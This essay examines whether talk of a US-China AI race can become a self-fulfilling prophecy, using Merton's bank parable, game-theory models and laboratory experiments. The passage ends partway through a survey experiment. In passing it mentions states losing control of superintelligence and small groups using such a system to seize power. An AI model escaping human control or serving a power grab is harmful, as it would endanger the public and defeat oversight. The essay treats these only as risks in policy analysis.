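# Can belief in an AI race create the race it describes?

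## The claim and its rival explanations

Many American officials, executives and investors describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The programme would be aimed at "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work). They add that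 China may feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race takes hold. If they are right, a programme like the one the commission recommended could help to create the race.

Here, a race is a contest in which each side moves faster, or takes more risk, than it otherwise would because of how fast it expects a rival to move. Two companies that build quickly because customers pay them to are not racing. The race narrative is the story that rivals are competing to reach advanced AI first and that coming second would be very damaging. Underlying incentives are the gains and dangers, such as revenue or a real military threat, that would push an actor to move fast regardless of the narrative. The question is whether belief in the narrative adds speed beyond what those incentives would produce, and whether it draws in rivals who would otherwise stay out. The two answers could differ, since the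 narrative might speed up a country that was already hurrying without creating a new competitor.

Much of the narrative's force comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. An analyst of Chinese technology writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and describes how an AI past some threshold might improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks or hours, giving the lab or state that controlled it such a lead. The analyst is sceptical. The disagreement matters because, if such a lead is possible, arriving a few months late could mean permanent subjection.

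### Merton's bank

Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is the classic statement of the idea that a belief can produce its own evidence. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, told a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing and can quickly turn a large part of its resources into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. The rumour is false on Wednesday morning, but no bank can pay all its depositors on the same day. When enough of them believe the rumour and queue for their money, they make it true, and the bank has failed by the end of Thursday.

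Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false idea true. He observed that predictions about people can change what they do, unlike predictions about Halley's comet, which don't affect its path. In one of his examples, two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

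A self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at first, or it doesn't explain the outcome. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been accurate, and the panic would at most have brought the closure forward. Both cases end with a failed bank and a rumour that came true, so someone who sees only the outcome cannot tell them apart. Merton called this a "reign of error", because the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Anyone who thinks that American talk created a race with China therefore has to show what China was doing before the talk could have affected it, since evidence that China is hurrying now would not settle the matter.

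Merton's war example resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe. However, a security dilemma can occur without any false beliefs, because each government may correctly see that the other's new weapons could hurt it.

### Four links

The race narrative fulfils itself only if four things happen in order: the narrative changes what its hearers believe, the belief changes how they act, their rival responds to those actions, and the response seems to confirm the narrative. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

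People who hear that there is an AI race may have believed it already, or may repeat the claim without accepting it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet Krishnan serves an administration whose AI plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Evidently an official can talk of a race without believing in a race to AGI.

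Belief in a race may also have no effect on what governments do. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced AI chips and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture, whatever its leaders say.

The rival might ignore the other side's efforts or give in rather than speed up. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) suggests that organisations pushing competition with China probably expect a decisive American lead to make Beijing negotiate peacefully. Werner fears that a China convinced it could not catch up would instead try to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips, which would be disastrous but would not be a race. The effect of expecting a race also depends largely on what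 the rival wants. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, so expecting a race is enough to start one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the expectation makes no difference.

Even if a rival does speed up, this need not confirm the story, because observers might conclude that the rival was responding to them. Merton gave reasons to doubt that they would. In writing about ethnic prejudice, he described a "moral alchemy" by which people judge the same behaviour differently depending on who shows it, so that "I am firm" but "he is pigheaded". Government officials are prone to something similar, seeing their own country's chip factories as prudence and a rival's as ambition.

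### Three explanations of the same facts

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave the first full statement of the view that the story drives the race, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated the narrative and an actual race as two sources of risk, and worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also granted that the talk had some basis in fact, because research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals for AI leadership. Part of their answer was to look for other ways to describe AI development, which would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that draws on their paper, adds that for safety it hardly matters whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", since either makes precautions less likely.

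Later versions of the claim go further. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the arms race narrative rests on a mistaken view of AI's risks and adds new ones. Werner described a feedback loop in which Western talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to accelerate, which makes Western governments feel justified in accelerating too. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was arguing that the US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Contributors to an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) think the framing's power lies less in its accuracy than in its ability to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The original warning about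 careless language has thus become a claim about Merton's mechanism, which is much harder to establish.

People who think that incentives drive the race say this claim gets the cause wrong. They argue that companies and governments hurry because advanced AI promises enormous wealth and military power, and that people who talk of a race are only describing what is already happening. A prominent example is the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models. Quartz summarized its thesis as saying that the prize is so attractive, and its strategic value so obvious, that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. The security side of the case appears in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of 62 publications by He and Heeks. The argument is that most AI has both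 civilian and military uses, that it is harder than missiles to contain within borders, and that states have already invested heavily in military versions. He and Heeks report that Chinese military experts call such capabilities "a focal point in major power competition". If this is right, a government would still be in a race even if it stopped talking about one.

The trouble with this account is that the prize is still largely an expectation, since nobody has yet held a decisive strategic advantage from AI. How much a government should risk to be first therefore depends on what it believes about such an advantage, and it gets those beliefs partly from the people who describe AI development as a race. Revenue and known military uses are fairly clearly underlying incentives, but the supposed value of permanent dominance is harder to classify.

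Other writers ask who gains from the story of an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric to hold off regulation, citing Senator Ted Cruz's advice to outrace China "in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries. One of them, the head of DeepMedia AI, cautioned against adopting regulations that China has put in place. Opponents of regulation can therefore cite both the risk that China will win the race and the fact that China has AI rules of its own.

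Companies also use the race story to argue for opposite policies. Transformer reports that Anthropic's Amodei has cited the Chinese threat in calling for tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America "wins" by sharing its technologies with the world. Commercial interest could explain this split, but so could honest disagreement, since cutting off China's chips makes most sense to people who think AGI is near.

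People can use the race story to serve their interests while sincerely believing it. According to He and Heeks, some critics of the rhetoric attribute it partly to genuine belief. Werner suspects that venture capitalists and firms that profit from geopolitical tension are acting out of financial interest, but finds in the early writings of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all.

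All three explanations can be true together. A company may hurry for profit, find that talk of China wins it lighter rules, believe most of what it says, and alarm Beijing into starting a programme it would not otherwise have begun. A passage in Nature combines two of the explanations, saying that talk of an all-powerful AI fuels competition between nations and that this suits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Merton thought that people who use a claim for their own ends could come to believe it. He called "self-hypnosis through one's own propaganda" "a not infrequent phase" of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Exposing a speaker's motives does not cancel the effect on listeners, because an insincere warning can frighten them as easily as a sincere one.

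### Companies and states

Some of the disagreement comes from treating a race between the United States and China and a race between companies as one contest. In the passage quoted above, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes on to say that the race to AGI that does exist is between companies, mostly headquartered in the United States. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes the same distinction, contrasting Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term developmental goals.

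If frontier labs were already racing one another when people began to say so, that story was true from the start. Repeating it might still speed up the race, but the story would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy. The story of a race with China is a better candidate, though it could also speed up AI without any Chinese response. If Congress leaves the labs unregulated out of fear of China, they can race each other faster. The story would then have the effect its critics complain of without drawing a second state into a race.

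### Telling the explanations apart

Merton thought that history supplies a test of such prophecies. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, because thousands of Black workers who were out of work and shut out of the unions had taken jobs with employers facing strikes. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

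There has been no test as clean in AI. The nearest equivalent would be a change in what people believe about a rival while the profits and dangers stay the same. If they then changed pace, belief would be part of the cause. Real events tend to change beliefs and incentives together. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to rescind the previous administration's order on AI. The release changed American beliefs about China, but it also gave American companies a stronger competitor, so a faster pace afterwards would fit either explanation. Experiments can hold the incentives fixed, though in an artificial setting.

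Another way to test the claim is to look at what happens after a mistaken belief is corrected. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. If an actor learns that its rival was never ahead, or never racing, and keeps up the same pace, something other than the belief must be sustaining it. That could be the underlying incentives, or contracts, jobs and budgets that the original fear created and that have outlasted it. Such cases are therefore better evidence of what keeps a race going than of what started it.

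Evidence of a rival reacting to talk alone, after a speech or a report and before any change in policy, would also help. The reactions that Werner cites came after a policy change. China limited its exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, but Washington had already restricted chip sales. A government can respond to losing its chip supply without believing in a race. A remark from Shanghai comes closer. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was there for an AI conference in the summer of 2025 when the United States published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said the plan's first line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one comment, and the plan was policy as well as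 talk. But it suggests how words might matter even if Beijing never ordered anyone to go faster, by weakening the people in the rival country who want restraint.

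## When expecting a race is enough to start one

Whether expecting a race can start one depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work this out. Suppose two states each choose between developing advanced AI carefully and racing, which here means taking the faster and riskier course. Each must choose before it sees what the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs on an invented scale, and the other state's payoffs are the same.

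| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If a state was certain that its rival would be careful, it would be careful too, because its payoff would be 4, compared with 3 for racing. If it was certain that its rival would race, it would also race, because its payoff would be 2, compared with 0 for being careful. This is an assurance game, which some writers on AI call a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game.

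Real governments are rarely certain what a rival will do. If a state thinks its rival will race with probability p, its expected payoff is 4 − 4p from being careful and 3 − p from racing, so racing is better once p exceeds one third. A state that puts the chance at 20 per cent expects 3.2 from being careful and 2.8 from racing, so it stays careful. At 50 per cent, it expects 2 from being careful and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

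Imagine that each state starts with an estimate of 20 per cent that the other will race, and that neither means to race. A story that the other side is racing then spreads in both countries and raises both estimates to 50 per cent. Both states race, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. The story was false at first and became true because it spread, like the rumour about Merton's bank.

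If the payoff for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the loser for good, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff for racing is now 5 − 3p, compared with 4 − 4p for being careful, so racing is the better choice whatever p is.

Racing may also carry dangers of its own, such as losing control of the AI. Suppose a state expects these to reduce its payoff by c whenever it races. In the original game, the threshold rises from one third to (1 + c)/3, so if c is 0.5, a state will race only if it thinks its rival more likely than not to do so. With the larger prize, the states still race whatever they expect of each other if c is below 1. But if c is 1.5, racing against a careful rival is worth only 3.5, less than the 4 from being careful too. That makes it an assurance game again, with a threshold of one half, so each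 state's choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival, even though neither trusts the other more than before.

### What a story can change

A story can therefore change p, the prize or c. The usual race narrative, that China is racing and the winner will dominate, raises both p and the prize. Telling officials that fears about AI safety are overblown lowers c, which also makes racing look better.

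Only a belief about p, the probability that the rival will race, can make itself true. If a state races because it wrongly believes that its rival is racing, the rival may respond by racing too. But racing because of a false belief that superintelligence will bring permanent dominance doesn't make such dominance possible. A false belief about the prize can still lead to a race, though. A state that believes the prize is worth 5 will race whatever it expects its rival to do. A rival that doesn't share this mistake may put the prize at only 3 and prefer mutual care, but once it understands what the first state believes, its own p rises to 1 and it races too.

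The race narrative also includes the claim that coming second would be terrible. Believing this lowers the 0 in the table, which is the payoff to a careful state facing a racing rival. If that payoff falls to −20, racing becomes the better choice once p exceeds 1 in 23, or about 4 per cent. A state that was sure its rival would be careful would still choose to be careful. Fear of losing therefore cannot by itself turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make a slight suspicion enough to start a race.

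All these thresholds come from one formula. Suppose a state loses a by racing when its rival is careful (4 − 3 = 1 in the table) and loses b by being careful when its rival races (2 − 0 = 2). In an assurance game, racing is better once p, the probability that the rival races, exceeds a/(a + b).

### How fear spreads

Long before anyone modelled AI races, the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how rivalries go wrong. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who takes concessions for weakness, so the remedy is firmness. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each arms out of fear and takes the other's arming as a sign of hostility, so firmness makes things worse. Both models predict that the rival will build weapons, so a government can't tell from the weapons alone which model applies. It has to guess the rival's reasons, and a wrong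 guess in either direction could be disastrous.

The RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) draws on Jervis's work on the security dilemma to explain that states are especially likely to threaten each other by accident when weapons for attack and defence look alike. AI is a hard case because it has both civilian and military uses.

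It may take very little to start an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied a game in which two players decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each player has a propensity to arm, called its type, that the other cannot see. Players of nearly all types would most like neither side to arm, but would arm if they expected the other to. Players of the few remaining types would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which the game has only one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither player would gain by changing course alone), and in it an arms race is certain.

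Some invented figures show how a few hostile rivals can lead everybody to arm. Suppose that 2 in every 100 possible rivals are hostile, and another 3 are so nervous that a 2 per cent chance of facing an armed rival is enough to make them arm. The chance of facing an armed rival is now 5 per cent, which is enough to make the next most nervous group arm, and so on until everybody does. In a 2001 version of the paper, Baliga and Sjöström called this a multiplier effect. The chain stops if at some stage too few players are nervous enough to arm. In the table above, both states have a threshold of one third and know this about each other, so a 2 per cent chance of hostility would not make them arm. The spread of fear therefore depends both on the small chance that the other side is hostile and on each side being unsure how nervous the other is.

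Talk can sometimes prevent this. Baliga and Sjöström added a stage of cheap talk, in which the players exchange messages that don't affect the payoffs or bind anyone before they choose. If hostile types are rare enough, the game then has an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens, even though hostile players can lie. But the players could also ignore each other's messages, which would leave them where they started, so the result shows only that talk can work. For AI, it suggests that declarations of restraint by Washington or Beijing might do some good if each thinks the other very unlikely to be determined to race, but it gives little reason for hope if either thinks this likely.

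The fear can also come from a third party, such as a politician or an arms manufacturer who wants one state to race. A public warning that this state is about to race alarms its rival. It also gives the state itself a reason to race, because it knows that its rival has heard the warning and may act on it. The warning need not convince either state, so long as each suspects that it has convinced the other. This works only on states that respond to racing by racing. A state that would rather give way than race against a determined rival, like a driver in the game of chicken, will back down in response to the same warning.

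Spirals that begin by mistake may also end without outside help. In 2014 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky published a model in which successive generations of two groups deal with each other, know little of the past, and sometimes mistake a friendly act for a hostile one. One mistake sets off a run of hostile acts, each a reply to the last. The longer the run lasts, the less people can infer from it about whether the other group is really hostile, since it could easily have started with an error. Eventually someone realizes this and tries a friendly act. If the other group is not hostile, peace returns until the next mistake.

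This is encouraging for rivalries that last for generations, but it may not help much with AGI, which Abraham and colleagues treat as a one-time event that ends the game. Two states could finish a race before either had reason to wonder whether the race had started by mistake.

### Knowing too much about a rival

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many safety precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins. If the winner has taken too few precautions, the result may be a disaster for everyone. The danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would mind another team winning.

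They also found that danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an information hazard. A plausible explanation is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution to drop to get ahead, and its rival can make the same calculation and has to respond. Without that knowledge, a team would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain.

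If that is right, a race story can do harm even when it is accurate. A truthful report that two labs are level might make both less careful, adding risk without being a self-fulfilling prophecy. Teams that learn they are far apart could become more careful, because they have less to gain from cutting corners. The effect of openness on safety may therefore depend largely on how close the race is. Abraham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) among studies of how changing what rivals know, or what they pay for computing power, can promote cooperation.

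The 2016 model covers how carefully teams compete once they are already in a race. Abraham and colleagues object that it leaves out the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest. The model can therefore help explain how belief might speed up an existing race, but it is of little use for judging whether belief could draw in a state that would otherwise have stayed out.

### Which game are states in?

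Since 2024, several writers have tried to work out whether a race to AGI or superintelligence would be an assurance game, in which expectations matter, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which they don't.

In the RAND model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. Before subtracting c, a country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a coordination game in which both going slowly and both going fast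 are stable.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 and losing 2, and that the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. But once either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. If that harm is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect the other to do. If it is 2, each prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues leave open which of these games states are in. They also find that mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once one country accelerates, the other can't avoid the shared harm by holding back.

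In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence is against a state's own interest. They start from the racers' premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack before the system was finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home. Given these dangers, they think each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it believed others would.

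The paper's example shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on belief. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If American officials had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 per cent, the same reasoning would have led them to stop.

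Katzke and Futerman reply that states could check on each other. A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and they think even imperfect verification would work, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. This seems only partly right. By the rule given earlier, the threshold also depends on how much a state loses by being careful while its rival races. If superintelligence brought complete dominance, that loss could be enormous, and a small doubt about the rival might be enough to start a race. Their argument is stronger if a race would probably ruin both sides, since a state would then lose less by holding back.

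In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They begin with the racers' view, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and unilateral restraint 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race would bring many dangers, including nuclear instability and less time for safety research. They lower racing alone to 3 because a leading state might never gain lasting dominance if its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and especially cooperation.

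They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the order is enough to show which change matters most. Lowering the value of mutual racing leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the value of racing alone to 3 ties it with mutual restraint, so a state certain that its rival will hold back has no preference, and the slightest doubt makes it race. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise the value of mutual restraint. As they present it, the case depends heavily on what cooperation would achieve. They could perhaps have relied more on the danger of racing, since a state racing alone can also lose control of its AI.

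Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own conduct affects the odds. By racing, a state may persuade its rival that it has to race too, or that mutual restraint is hopeless when it isn't. They say the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. They do not say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race.

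Roussel and colleagues consider two states, a leader and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither does, both race. Between these extremes, the game may be an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Or the leader may pause out of caution while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to catch up.

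Roussel and colleagues' formulas let us estimate when expectations determine whether states race. In this example, two evenly matched states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they illustrate, a mutual pause is stable if states rate catastrophe at about −1.6 or worse, but a mutual race remains stable until states rate it at about −8.9. Between those values, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At the higher level of uncertainty, the range shrinks to between about −0.8 and −2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. If they are right, confident predictions that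 it is coming could encourage racing by reducing that doubt, even without mentioning a rival.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model. If both sides pause, nothing happens. If one side builds superintelligence, the result is either victory or doom for everyone. Building against a rival that has paused is worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is how good victory is and D is how bad doom is. Above that threshold, the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

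According to the essay, how bad it would be to lose has no effect on which of the two games the states are in. In the RAND model it does, because a worse outcome for the loser widens the gap between A and B and can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. The two differ because restraint means different things in each. In the essay, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that trusts its rival has no defeat to fear. In the RAND model, two restrained countries still build AGI, only more slowly, and one of them still loses, so fear of losing is a reason to hurry even against a trusted rival. Anyone who hopes to calm a race by building trust therefore needs to say whether the two sides would be agreeing to stop or just to slow down.

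Beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter too. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from better AI. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 1, accelerating yields a net gain of 0.6 if AGI arrives. Suppose going slowly earns a country 0.2 more than accelerating in each round without AGI. Mutual restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 25 per cent. Countries that came to believe AGI was imminent could therefore start racing even if they hadn't changed their minds about the rival, the size of the prize or the danger. But the assumption that going slowly earns more in the meantime is questionable, at least for companies, which often win customers by releasing better models sooner.

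*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. So there is fairly wide agreement that enough danger makes restraint possible. The disagreement is mostly about how much danger there is and how states weigh it against losing the race.

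### Payoffs that nobody has measured

One objection to all of these models is that nobody knows the real payoffs. People have disagreed even about which outcome is worst. Katzke and Futerman recall that when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might take the opposite view, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Such officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. Compton's ranking tends to produce an assurance game, while the Cold War ranking can easily produce a prisoner's dilemma.

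Decision-makers may not share their country's payoffs either. A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The essay's author doubted that government officials were taking this into account but thought that the heads of AI companies might be. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election may prefer short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

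The structure of the models is open to doubt, as are the numbers. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country that comes second might do better by learning from the leader, and that haste could cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow development. They also assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and say that differing perceptions would change the strategies. That assumption is a particular problem here, because part of the question is whether American and Chinese officials have heard different stories.

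The payoffs are so uncertain that an author can get either game by choosing suitable numbers, so the models cannot show that a story has caused a race. This objection doesn't favour the view that incentives alone drive the race either, because a government that can't measure the payoffs has to guess them, partly from the stories its officials hear.

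## Experiments and surveys on rivalry and falling behind

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown payoffs because researchers can set the payoffs and change only what people believe about a rival. No published experiment on AI races seems to have done exactly this. Existing experiments show how people respond to a rival's actual moves, or to arguments about a race that the researchers have told them is under way.

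### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the most direct laboratory version of an AI race. Its 338 participants played online in pairs, each acting for a company in a contest for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

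Unsafe moves also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did, but they carried the risk of a setback. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and would then lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

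These payoffs gave players a strong reason to outrun a careful rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 103 units, even with the 60 per cent maximum. Unlike in an assurance game, trusting a rival to be careful was therefore not reason enough to be careful. Yet if both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 27 units with the 60 per cent maximum and 7 with the 90 per cent maximum. With the 10 per cent maximum, each could expect 61, slightly more than if both had been careful.

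Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. After seeing these players' behaviour, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when it is low enough. But 69 per cent of the added group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, so the groups differed in more than risk.

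The findings about rivalry came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The clearest pattern was that players tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. In the fullest model, among players who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65 per cent of the time.

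The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in a model that left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite older contest experiments in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning, so the general idea does not depend on this experiment alone.

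Some of the apparent response to rivals may also reflect a player's own habits. A habitually reckless player may provoke a rival into choosing Unsafe and then keep choosing Unsafe, which would look in the data like a response to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore warn against treating the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next. In a separate model that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move fell to about 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

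A more basic limitation is that every pair was already in a race, with a prize for finishing first, so the experiment cannot show what would draw in someone who would otherwise have stayed out. Players also saw their rival's past moves and true position on the screen, so anyone who chose Unsafe after a rival had done so was reacting to what the rival had actually done. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct, but it did not test whether a false belief can change conduct.

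The opening round is a partial exception, because players had not yet seen their rival's choices and had to guess what the rival would do. Players who chose Unsafe in that round were somewhat more likely to choose it later. The researchers did not ask about expectations until after the race, when the answers could reflect what had happened in it.

### Descriptions and arguments

*Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) comes closer to testing belief. Participants from a British online panel competed in an all-pay auction, in which everybody pays what they bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The researchers' description of an AI opponent changed how participants competed, independently of what the opponent did, and the direction of the change depended on the wording. So a description can affect competition even when the payoffs stay the same.

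However, the descriptions concerned who or what people were facing, not how fast a rival was moving. The researchers measured beliefs only once, after the final round, so they could not tell whether a description changed people's expectations before it changed their behaviour. They also gave everyone in a session the same description, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results.

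An older experiment did use the race narrative itself. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a wider survey of American attitudes to AI, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups. One group read no article. Another read a nationalist article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead and quoting a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The other two groups read that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. One version of this article ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other ended with Stephen Hawking's view that AI posed grave dangers but that researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

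Everyone then rated two policies. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

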